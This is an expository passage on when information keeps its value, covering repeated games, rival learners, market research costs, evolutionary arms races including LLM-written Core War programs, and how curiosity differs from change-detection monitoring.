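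*Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (Bressaud and Quas, 2014) describes a simple example with two players, the informed Ian and the uninformed Una. In each round the world is in state 0 or 1, and both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. If both choices match the state, Una owes Ian 1. Otherwise she owes him nothing. The table shows what Ian wins.

| Ian's choice | State 0, Una plays 0 | State 0, Una plays 1 | State 1, Una plays 0 | State 1, Una plays 1 |
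|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ian sees the state before he chooses. Una never sees it, and she pays her debts only at the end of the game, so she can't work out the state from what she owes. She does see each of Ian's choices.

Suppose first that a fair coin toss sets the state once, and the state never changes. If Ian ignores what he knows and chooses at random, his choice matches Una's half the time, and the state agrees with them in half of those cases, so he wins each round with probability 1/4. If he always plays the number of the true state, he wins the first round with probability 1/2. But Una then knows the state and can play the other number forever, so Ian never wins again.

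Revealing the state only partly doesn't help Ian in the long run either. If Una gives state 1 a probability of θ and Ian then stops using his knowledge, the most he can guarantee per round is θ(1 − θ). This is 1/4 when θ is 1/2, but only 3/16 when θ is 1/4 or 3/4. Getting more information never lowers a lone agent's expected payoff, but here Una is the one getting it, and that lowers Ian's guaranteed payoff. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, the long-run value of this game is 1/4, the same as if Ian had known nothing. His knowledge can win him a little extra in a game of limited length, but its value per round falls to zero as the game gets longer.

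### How change protects the secret

Now suppose that a new coin toss sets the state in every round. Ian can play the true state every time. Una learns what the state was, but she can't use this to predict the next one. Whatever she plays matches the state half the time, so Ian wins an average of 1/2 per round. He can't do better, because Una can choose at random and fail to match the state half the time. If Ian couldn't see the state, he would win only 1/4 per round. Seeing it is therefore worth 1/4 per round forever, which is perpetual value in the strong sense.

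Between these extremes, let p be the probability that the state stays the same from one round to the next. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, proved that for p between 1/2 and 2/3 the value of the game is

p / (4p − 1).

At p = 1/2 this gives 1/2, as it should. At p = 2/3 it gives 0.4, which we can check by tracking Una's beliefs.

Suppose Una currently gives state 1 a probability of 2/3. If the state is 0, Ian plays 0. If it is 1, he tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1. Three cases are then equally likely for Una: the state is 0 and Ian plays 0, the state is 1 and Ian plays 1, or the state is 1 and Ian plays 0. Whichever number Una picks, Ian wins in exactly one of these cases, so his chance of winning is 1/3.

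If Ian plays 1, Una knows that the state was 1, and she gives it a probability of 2/3 again in the next round. If he plays 0, she can't tell which state it was, so in the next round she thinks both equally likely. Ian then plays the true state and wins with probability 1/2. This reveals the state, so Una again gives one state a probability of 2/3. In the long run, her beliefs are uneven in three fifths of rounds and even in the rest. Ian's average is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.4.

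Una can also hold Ian to 0.4 by playing the opposite of his last choice with probability 4/5. If Ian always plays the true state, the state stays the same with probability 2/3, and Una then matches it with probability 1/5. When the state switches, she matches it with probability 4/5. Ian wins 2/3 × 1/5 + 1/3 × 4/5 = 0.4 per round. Hörner and colleagues prove that no other strategy of Ian's does better against hers.

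| Chance that the state stays the same (p) | Ian's average win | Value of seeing the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.429 | 0.179 |
| 2/3 | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| 0.759 | 0.348 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 |

Above p = 2/3, the formula gives only an upper limit on the value. Hörner and colleagues found the exact value for one p in this range, about 0.759. Bressaud and Quas proved that the strategy Ian used in the check above, adjusted to Una's current beliefs, remains optimal up to p = 0.719. It is not optimal at some value of p between 0.719 and 0.733, so the best way to use a slowly changing secret is complicated even in this small game.

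A simpler argument shows that Ian can keep benefiting from his knowledge even when the state changes very rarely. Suppose Una thinks both states equally likely, and Ian plays the true state with probability 1/2 + δ. His chance of winning that round rises by δ/2. Una's belief then shifts by δ, which lowers Ian's chance of winning the next round by at most δ² if he stops using his knowledge. If the state never changes, he loses δ² in every later round, which eventually outweighs the gain. If it sometimes changes, Una's belief drifts back towards even and the loss fades, so the total loss is smaller than the gain when δ is small enough. Ian can wait until Una's belief is almost even and repeat this forever.

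As in the recheck model, the change has to be unpredictable. Hörner and colleagues show that the game has the same value for p and 1 − p, so Ian is back to 1/4 if the state switches in every round.

Renault concludes that when the state changes, using information is different from revealing relevant information. What Una learns from Ian's choices goes out of date, while Ian gets fresh information every round. Faster change made it harder for an agent in the recheck model to profit from what it learned. In Renault's game, faster change makes seeing the state more valuable, as long as p is between 1/2 and 2/3, because the opponent has less time to use what the agent has revealed.

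This value depends on Ian seeing the state for free. If he had to pay, he would give at most 0.15 per round to see the state every round when p is 2/3. Una would pay up to 0.4 for the same information, because she could then always play the opposite of the state and owe nothing.

### When information hurts its holder

Extra information cannot lower the payoff that a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game. The player can ignore it and use its old minimax strategy, which guarantees as much as before even if the opponent knows about the new information. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) uses this reasoning in games like Ian and Una's, where telling the uninformed player more before play cannot hurt that player.

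In other games, information can hurt the player who has it. Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir analysed such cases in 1990. In a game like one of theirs, a card is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour aloud, and then the second player does. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

When neither player has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour, because a 50% chance of 6 is better than a certain 2. Each player expects 3. If the first player has seen the card and the second player knows this, naming the opposite colour no longer works, because the first player could name the true colour and take the 6. The second player therefore copies the first, and each gets 2, so looking at the card has lowered the first player's payoff by 1. If the first player could look in secret,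 the second would still name the opposite colour, and the first would get 6 every time. The first player is therefore hurt by the second player's knowledge of the look. Promising to ignore the card wouldn't help, because the second player would have no reason to believe the promise.

Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can also hurt everyone who receives it. Suppose exactly one of two farmers will lose the whole harvest this year, each is equally likely to be the one, and the other will harvest 100 sacks. If they agree in advance to share equally, each is certain to get 50. If a forecast first reveals whose crop will fail, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer still gets 50 sacks on average, but the forecast replaces a certain 50 with an even chance of 100 or nothing. If a farmer's wellbeing is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with, the forecast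 lowers his average wellbeing from about 7.1 to 5.

Neither result contradicts Good's theorem about free evidence, because the theorem doesn't cover games like these, where one player's observation changes what the other player does. If the first player faces a new card and a new partner every day, and each partner can tell whether the first player has looked, the first player has a reason every day to refuse a free look and would give up as much as 1 to avoid it.

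## What happens when rivals learn too

The player who chose heads 60% of the time in matching pennies never noticed that the agent had started playing heads every round. A rival that learns would notice and play tails more often, and the agent would then need new information. Whether this goes on forever depends on whether two learners can learn to predict each other. Game theorists have proved that they can under one set of assumptions and that they can't under another that looks almost the same.

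### How two learners can finish learning

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, and starts with beliefs about the strategies the others may be using. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history, so it can include reactions to what other players do. Each player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted payoff.

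Kalai and Lehrer proved that if players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies they really use, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs meet this condition if each player gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small, which Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*.

A grain is enough because it limits how many bad forecasts a player can make. Suppose a player gives its rival's true strategy a prior probability of w. The player then assigns any sequence of the rival's actions at least w times its true probability. Bad forecasts push the assigned probability below the true one, but the ratio of the two can't fall below w. If the rival has two actions, the squared errors of all the player's forecasts add up to at most ln(1/w)/2 on average, even over an infinite game. When w is one in a million, this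 limit is about 6.9, so the player's forecast is off by ten percentage points or more in at most about 690 rounds on average.

The player therefore has only a limited amount to learn about its rival, as with an unchanging environment. In matching pennies, both players end up close to tossing fair coins, so neither has anything more to gain from studying the other.

Learning can also end while there is still something worth finding out. The survey article *Belief Learning* points out that Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict only what actually happens, and may be wrong forever about how a rival would respond to an action they never take. Suppose two shops charge a high price because each expects a price cut to start a ruinous price war. Each correctly predicts that the other will keep charging the high price, so neither sees any reason to change its beliefs. If one of them is wrong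 about the price war, it never finds out, much as Rothschild's seller never learns the true demand curve.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to get

The economist John Nachbar argued that players with sensible beliefs often won't have the grain of truth that the theorem needs. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown, fixed bias. If the player who wants to match has seen 51 heads in 100 rounds, it thinks heads slightly more likely and plays heads every round until the count tips the other way. Both players choose in this way, so neither is tossing a coin, and each has given the other's real strategy a probability of zero.

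The problem remains even if players allow for more complicated rivals. If each player believes that the other reacts only to the last ten rounds, the best reply requires remembering more than ten. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs are diverse enough will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not use. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended this to a general impossibility theorem. For a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once: the players can learn every strategy they consider possible, those strategies are varied enough, and they include a best reply for each player.

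Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, explains the theorem with an "evil twin", a rival against which a player's strategy is a mistake. A varied set of possible rivals includes an evil twin for any strategy the player might follow. A player who learned to predict this rival would have to abandon the strategy, so the strategy can't be a best reply in every case the player considers possible.

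Norman objects that many evil twins also harm themselves. If two people are trying to meet, someone who persistently goes to the wrong place misses the meeting too, so a rational player doesn't need to be able to learn about such a rival. Norman requires only that players can learn to predict rational play, and proves that Bayesian learning can then reach equilibrium in many coordination games. But this solution doesn't work in matching pennies, because the evil twin wins whatever the other player loses.

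Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found a way to include matching pennies. They constructed a set containing every strategy a computer program could follow, along with the best replies of players whose beliefs cover the whole set. The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Players with these beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In matching pennies, if they discount the future heavily, they come to play heads about half the time.

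Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the original takes with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues' set includes a strategy without such a counterpart. In round t, this strategy uses the oracle to find out what program number t would do, then does the opposite. A computer can approximate the construction more and more closely, but can't determine how close the approximation is at any given time. Their theorem therefore proves that consistent beliefs of this kind exist, but doesn't provide a practical way to hold them.

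### Rational players who can't predict each other

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) replaces the money in matching pennies with prizes. If both players choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milkshake. If their choices differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Each player's tastes are fixed but unknown to the other.

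In the formal version, a small random amount drawn from a continuous range is added to every payoff once, before the first round. The players know this range and the probabilities, but each sees only its own payoffs. Foster and Young assume that players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, but place no other restriction on what players believe or how they learn. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of its forecasts falls to zero, so it may still make an occasional bad forecast.

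They prove that if the added amounts are small enough, at least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict the other, and play will never come close to equilibrium. The result covers every two-player zero-sum game in which equilibrium requires both players to give every action some probability.

The proof is easiest to follow for players who care only about the next round. Suppose A gets 1.1 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 otherwise. If q is the probability that A gives to B playing heads, the two choices are equally good for A only when

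1.1q − (1 − q) = (1 − q) − q,

which gives q = 2/4.1, or about 0.488. At any other forecast, however slightly different, a rational player A picks one side for certain. A's learning rule can produce only one forecast after each history, and the list of possible histories is fixed before chance sets A's payoffs. The probability that the payoffs make A exactly indifferent at any forecast on the list is therefore zero.

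So both players choose a side with certainty in every round. If each could predict the other's choice, one of them would have a reason to switch. At least one player must therefore be forecasting badly.

Players who care about the future might take turns or use other elaborate plans, so the proof needs more steps to cover them. Each player can guarantee itself roughly zero by tossing a fair coin, and the two players' payoffs add up to roughly zero, so if both forecast well, neither can expect to win much from the rest of the game. Both must therefore randomise in every round of some long stretch, because a player who was predictable in even one round would give the other a profit. To keep randomising, a player must be indifferent between, for example, playing heads throughout the stretch and playing tails throughout. Heads becomes steadily more attractive as its payoff rises, so at most one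 exact payoff makes the two plans equally good, and the chance of drawing that payoff is again zero.

### Why both theorems are true

The two theorems differ in how much probability the players can give to the truth. If each player's payoffs come from a finite list, the true payoffs have positive probability, and the players may reach equilibrium as Kalai and Lehrer describe. If the payoffs can be any number in a continuous range, each exact number has probability zero, so the players' beliefs contain no grain of truth about the strategy that a rival with those payoffs will use.

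A player may know its rival's payoff almost exactly and still be unable to predict the rival's next action. Suppose two short-sighted players each know how the other's action depends on its private payoff, which lies somewhere in a range. The rival plays heads if its payoff is in the upper part of the range and tails if it is in the lower part. At equilibrium the split is near the middle, so each action roughly halves the range of payoffs that are still possible. After 20 rounds, the player knows its rival's payoff to within about a millionth of the original range. But the rival's next action depends on which half of the remaining range its payoff is in, so it is still as hard to predict as a coin toss.

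The player therefore learns something in every round forever, but its predictions never improve. A reliable tip about the rival's next action would be worth about 1 each round, but past actions don't provide one. In this respect, the rival resembles the option that reset every round.

The result also depends on players optimising perfectly. A player willing to accept a payoff slightly below the best could randomise even when one side looked a little better. In Wyeth and colleagues' model, players optimise perfectly, but payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can make the two actions exactly equal in value. *Belief Learning* notes that play can look like equilibrium even in Foster and Young's game. Someone who knew the players' payoffs but not how they chose their actions would see heads and tails in the right proportions, without an obvious pattern.

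### Learning that goes in circles

Most learners use simpler rules than these. A common family of rules adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, while still giving the others some probability. The exponential weights in Exp3 are one example, although Exp3 has to estimate the payoffs it doesn't see. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies what happens when players using such rules face each other in zero-sum games.

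Each player's static regret per unit of time falls towards zero whatever the others do, so by this measure everyone learns well. But if equilibrium requires every player to use all of its actions, the players' strategies don't converge to it. From almost any starting point, the strategies keep moving and return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often.

Matching pennies gives a simple case. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose heads. If both adjust continuously using exponential weights, the product

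p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

never changes. Suppose the player who wants to match starts at p = 0.8 while the other starts at q = 0.5, so the product is 0.04. The other player shifts towards tails and reaches q = 0.2 just as p has fallen back to 0.5. The matching player then follows towards tails, reaching p = 0.2 as q returns to 0.5, and the pair continue round the cycle. If they ever reached equilibrium at 0.5 each, the product would be 0.0625, which is impossible.

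The general proof uses the running totals of how much better one action would have done than another. A set of possible starting points for these totals keeps the same volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a single point. A quantity like the product above also stays constant, which prevents the set from drifting away without limit. A system that moves in a confined space and preserves volume must eventually return near its starting point.

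Over a long time, each player's average strategy is still the equilibrium one, but these averages don't show what is left to learn. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time on average and breaks even. At some moments, though, one player chooses heads 80% of the time, and someone who knew this could earn 0.6 per round, three times the most anyone could win from the 60% player.

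Rock-paper-scissors can produce less regular movement. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models two players who try to improve their average scores by gradually changing how often they use each action. In the zero-sum version, the players' strategies either follow a simple path or move chaotically, depending on where they start. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. An opponent would therefore have to keep observing chaotic play to exploit it, whereas it could learn a simple cycle once.

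These patterns also appear outside small zero-sum games. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) used randomly generated two-player games and found that learning sometimes settled, sometimes cycled and sometimes became chaotic. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that when players have many possible actions, the range of conditions under which learning settles at a single point shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in human play too, in a laboratory experiment where people played against randomly chosen members of a group.

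Other learning rules do settle. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the rival will choose each action as often as it has in the past. *Belief Learning* reports that a version with only approximate optimisation settles close to equilibrium in every zero-sum game. But the same survey reports a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that every learning rule fails to settle in some game if players have limited memory and ignore their rivals' payoffs.

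In a zero-sum game, players lose nothing on average by cycling through strategies, but this isn't true when they have interests in common. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a large population in which everyone repeatedly chooses between two options that get worse as more people use them. Suppose the options are two equally good roads, and the delay on each is half the share of drivers who use it. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and everyone's delay is 0.25.

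In Bielawski and colleagues' model, drivers who adjust slowly settle into this equilibrium. If they all adjust at a rate of 11 on the model's scale, they overreact, and 90% take one road one day and the other road the next. Each road still carries half the traffic on average, but the average cost rises to 0.41. If the roads differ and drivers adjust fast enough, traffic becomes chaotic. The average traffic on each road still converges to its equilibrium value, but the drivers are worse off.

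A driver who recognised the daily alternation could always take the empty road, at a cost of 0.05. But if many drivers did this, the pattern would disappear, and so would the benefit of recognising it.

### Markets that must reward research

Investors face the same problem. If a price already reflects everything known about a company, an investor can buy at that price without doing any research. But if everyone does this, nobody does the research that keeps the price accurate, and an investor who starts doing it will make money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modeled this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) and concluded that when research is costly, prices can't reflect everything researchers know.

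In their model, traders choose between paying a fee c to learn something about an asset's payoff and relying on what the price reveals. The price also moves for reasons unrelated to the payoff, such as random changes in supply, so it reveals the researchers' knowledge only in part. Traders start or stop doing research until it is worth exactly what it costs:

c = ln(V_U / V_I) / (2a).

Here V_U is the variance of the payoff for someone who sees only the price, V_I is the variance for someone who has also done the research, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a is 1 and research costs 0.05, V_U must be about 10.5% higher than V_I. If the cost doubles, the gap must be about 22%. Cheaper research makes prices more accurate, but some gap remains as long as research costs anything.

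If new facts about the asset keep arising, knowing them is worth c, the cost of research, in every period. Information then has perpetual value in the strong sense, even though traders all learn from one another through the price. But researchers make no net gain, because they pay c for the information. This value also depends on the random movements in the price. Without them, the price would reveal what any researcher knew, so nobody could recover the cost of research, and the market would have no equilibrium.

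Investors keep paying for research. Kenneth French estimated in *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008) that between 1980 and 2006, investors in the US stock market spent 0.67% of its total value each year trying to beat it. Investors as a group can't outperform the market they own, so this spending doesn't show that the research was worth the money. French calculated that the typical investor would have earned more by holding the whole market.

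### How fast a published discovery wears out

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured what happens to a profitable discovery when others can read about it. They collected 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict which stocks would do better than others. For each, they followed a portfolio that bought the stocks with the best predicted returns and bet against those with the worst. They compared its returns during the years covered by the original study, between then and publication, and after publication.

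McLean and Pontiff found that portfolio returns were 26% lower after the original study period but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. The first fall can't be due to investors reading the published article, and McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on how much the original studies overstated returns by selecting patterns that were partly luck. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research.

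The returns didn't disappear, and they remained higher for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are risky or hard to trade. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, since investors have less incentive to remove a pricing error when acting on it is costly.

Later studies disagree about how much of the decline is due to rivals learning. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that luck had inflated the reported returns by only about 12%, too little to explain the fall after publication. But Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, in *Anomalies Across the Globe* (2020), examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that obstacles to trading protect the returns elsewhere.

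*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022), by Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, makes it harder to single out publication as the cause. They mechanically searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the past. The ratios they found kept about half of their predictive power after the period used to find them, much the same as predictors in academic journals. Investors may have discovered many of these patterns without help from academics, or the searches may have picked up more luck than the other estimates allow.

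On any of these accounts, investors can't expect a discovery to keep its full original value. To keep the same advantage, they have to keep finding new patterns, and the evidence on old patterns doesn't show how long there will be new ones to find.

### Running to stay in place

According to the *Red Queen hypothesis* in biology, organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their position relative to competitors, predators and parasites that are also evolving. Leigh Van Valen proposed it in 1973 after finding that groups of organisms seemed to go extinct at a roughly constant rate, regardless of how long they had existed. The name comes from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

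It is hard to tell from the results of a contest between learning rivals whether they are improving. If two rivals improve equally, each keeps winning half the time, but the same is true if they cycle through the same strategies. An experimenter can look for new kinds of behaviour, or test the competitors against opponents they have never met.

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described simulated teams that learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers later learned to ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too. The teams went through six stages of strategy, counting the simple chasing at the start. Each advance made the other side's knowledge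 inadequate, but six stages don't establish that new ones would have kept appearing.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses opponents from outside an arms race to test whether the race produces general improvement. The race takes place in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. A warrior can crash another by overwriting its instructions. Some warriors copy themselves around the memory, some scatter instructions that kill any program that runs them, and some search for opponents before attacking. At each step, the surviving warriors share a fixed reward, so a warrior gains by lasting longer and by eliminating others.

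The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. In each round of an arms race, the system searched for a new warrior that did well against the winners of earlier rounds. To avoid getting stuck, it kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, even if that warrior was weak overall. Without this variety, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

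For comparison, the researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but on average a single warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%. Each had learned to deal with its own opponent, and most of what it had learned was useless against others.

The researchers then ran 96 arms races from different starting warriors and tested the winners of each round against 317 human-written programs not used in training. Over successive rounds, the winners beat or tied with a growing share of these programs. One of the strongest winners beat 80% of them. Training against a changing series of rivals had therefore also improved the system's play against unfamiliar programs.

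As the arms races went on, warriors from different races became more alike in how well they did against each human opponent, and behaviour within each race changed less from round to round. Their code remained as varied as before, so different programs were producing similar behaviour. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

The convergence was weak. It appeared only in statistics from many runs, and by the fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Part of the slowdown within each race comes from the design. Old warriors never change, and in the full version each new warrior faces all of them. The latest winner is a tenth of the opposition when there are ten earlier winners, but only a hundredth when there are 100. Each new rival therefore puts less pressure on the next warrior to adapt,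 which need not happen when every competitor keeps learning. The design doesn't explain as easily why separate races with different starting warriors became more alike.

Remembering old rivals also reduced circular competition. When each warrior trained only against the previous winner, there were many groups of three in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Training against up to ten earlier winners cut the number of such groups by 77%. A system that forgets old rivals may have to relearn how to beat a strategy it has already defeated, so some of the endless learning in an arms race may come from forgetting rather than from anything new.

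## Whether lasting vigilance is curiosity or monitoring

An agent that rechecks an option whose value changes, or studies a rival that keeps learning, may gather information forever. Tim Tyler thought this kind of behaviour was what mattered about boredom, while Yudkowsky was asking whether the agent would want new things for their own sake. People use "curiosity" for both the behaviour and the desire.

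In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares distinguishes three senses of curiosity: something people enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in working out how the world operates. He argues that an effective agent will probably need the behaviours, since it has to notice what surprises it and keep attending until it has a usable explanation. But this doesn't show that it will have the drive or value discovery as an end. He makes the same point about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't need a fear of death to reject any route that leads in front of a truck, because it can't deliver the coffee after being run over.

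The results from bandit theory and game theory show how often an agent should gather information, whatever its motive. An agent might follow them by *monitoring*, which means checking known quantities for changes that would alter a decision.

### What psychologists and philosophers mean by curiosity

*The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) explains that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne classified curiosity in two ways. He separated perceptual curiosity, which draws an animal towards a novel sight or sound and fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge and which he thought mainly human. He also distinguished specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, a bored person's desire for almost any kind of stimulation. A forager that rechecks a patch needs a particular piece of information,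 whereas Yudkowsky's steady trickle of new things would satisfy something closer to diversive curiosity. Showing that a forager should recheck forever therefore doesn't show that it will want novelty in general.

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, interpreted curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge. Like hunger, it is sharpened by a little information and satisfied by enough. A changing world could therefore keep a person curious forever by opening new gaps as old ones closed. But Loewenstein also noted that curiosity is intense and short-lived, and that satisfying it tends to be disappointing. An agent that calculated the value of information correctly would not be disappointed on average, because it would expect each answer to be worth only what such answers usually are.

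Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defines curiosity as a desire to come to know something for its own sake. It would be odd to call someone curious for wanting to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open when they urgently need medicine, or for counting the stairs in a building because their boss asked. Haziza also discusses a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they are. A person may be very curious about the box and still leave it shut, because their wish to live is stronger. So whether an agent always looks doesn't by itself show whether it is curious.

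This definition may demand too much of animals. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* points out that a rat would need some idea of its own knowledge to want more of it. It proposes instead that a signal of ignorance in the brain directly triggers an urge to approach, sniff or watch, and that learning something is then rewarding. Similarly, a hungry animal eats without having nutrition as its goal. Dover (2023), in *Two kinds of curiosity*, raises a different objection, that accounts built around questions and their answers miss one form of curiosity.

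Observers often can't tell why an animal is looking. Kidd and Hayden describe a monkey that performs a task to earn a view of its surroundings. The monkey may enjoy looking, expect to see something useful, or follow a general policy of looking that natural selection favoured because looking was often beneficial. Kidd and Hayden therefore prefer a broad definition of curiosity as a drive for information, whatever its source. This definition is practical for laboratory work, but it blurs the difference between wanting knowledge and needing it. The problem is sometimes easier with an artificial agent, because we can read the rule it follows.

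### How a change detector works

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, is a simple rule for monitoring that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It suits tasks such as noticing that a factory machine has drifted out of adjustment. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain how it works. The user specifies two probability distributions in advance: f₀ for readings in normal conditions and f₁ for readings after the change. The detector keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each reading x, the new total is

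max(0, S + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

A reading that is more likely after the change raises the total, and one that is more likely in normal conditions lowers it. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The total can't fall below zero, so a long normal period doesn't count as evidence against a change that begins later. The detector stores only the current total.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which readings normally average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, the user keeps a running total, to which each reading x adds (x − 50)/5 − 1/2. The user keeps a second total to detect a fall of the same size. After the seventh reading, the true average jumps to about 56.5. The next five readings, 59.8, 59.5, 59.3, 55.7 and 57.2, raise the first total from 0.14 to 5.91. It passes the alarm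 threshold of 5 at the twelfth reading. A total of 5 means that the latest run of readings is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely if the average has risen by one standard deviation as if it hasn't.

With these settings, the detector gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings and takes about 10 readings to catch a real shift of one standard deviation. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but slows the detection of real shifts. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay is about ln γ / D, where γ is the average time between false alarms and D measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart. Here D is 1/2, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 readings to that delay. Lai and Robbins's formula for how often an agent must retry an inferior option, ln T / D, has the same form.

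The detector responds only to changes that move its totals. Suppose the readings stop being random and start to alternate exactly between 45 and 55. Anyone who glanced at the list would notice something strange, but if both totals start at zero, neither ever rises above 0.5, so the alarm never goes off.

The detector also doesn't identify the cause of a change it catches. In the textbook example, it estimates the new average at 55.19, and an automated factory would adjust the machine to lower the average by 5.19 without anyone having to find out why it rose.

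### Four tests

A villager living below a volcano and a volcanologist studying it may both watch it all their lives. Four questions help distinguish their interests.

One test of curiosity is whether the watcher seeks answers that could change no decision. The villager needs to know whether to leave, while the volcanologist also wants to know how the mountain formed, although the answer won't affect any evacuation. The test works best when the watcher has to give up little for an answer, since even a curious person may refuse to give up a lot for one, as with Haziza's box.

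One way to distinguish curiosity from monitoring is by whether the watcher forms new questions. A villager who watches a volcano has the same question every morning, whether it is about to erupt. When a volcanologist finds an unexpected gas in the crater, she has questions that nobody had thought of the day before.

One way to tell monitoring from curiosity is to see whether the watching stops when the threat does. If a volcano became extinct, a villager who had watched it for danger would have no more reason to look at it, but a volcanologist might find it even more interesting because it would be safe to climb inside.

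A watcher is curious, rather than only monitoring, if they would lose something by handing the job to a cheap device that reports only when a decision ought to change. A villager who watches a volcano for danger would lose nothing, because a reliable siren would provide everything that watching does. A volcanologist might also welcome instruments, but would want to see their readings, which this device would not show.

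The table applies these tests to four ways of gathering information.

| Method | Seeks answers that could change no decision? | Forms new questions? | Stops when the threat stops? | Would hand over the watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck rule | No | No | Yes, if the agent knows that change has ended | Yes |
| Change detector | No | No | No, it runs until someone turns it off | It is the cheap device |
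| Thompson sampling | Sometimes, as a side effect | No | Almost, as its beliefs settle | Yes |
| Modelling an inventive opponent | Not on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a device could do it |

The recheck rule is plainly monitoring. With a safe payoff of 0.8 and a 1% chance of a switch each period, an agent that follows the best rule earns 0.871 per period. If a lamp always showed the risky option's current state, the agent would earn 0.9. It would therefore give up as much as 0.029 per period for the lamp, and once it had the lamp, it would never visit the risky option just to check its state.

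Persistence is weak evidence of curiosity, because the change detector keeps running even after all change has ended, when any alarm it raises is false. In the bandit method of Huang and colleagues, the detector is a separate part that a designer can replace, and the learning algorithm doesn't receive the results of the forced checks. The method restarts after a change in any option, even one that leaves the best option the same. It does this for a practical reason, though it can look like an interest in irrelevant facts. Finding out whether the best option has changed takes about as much effort as learning which option is best from scratch.

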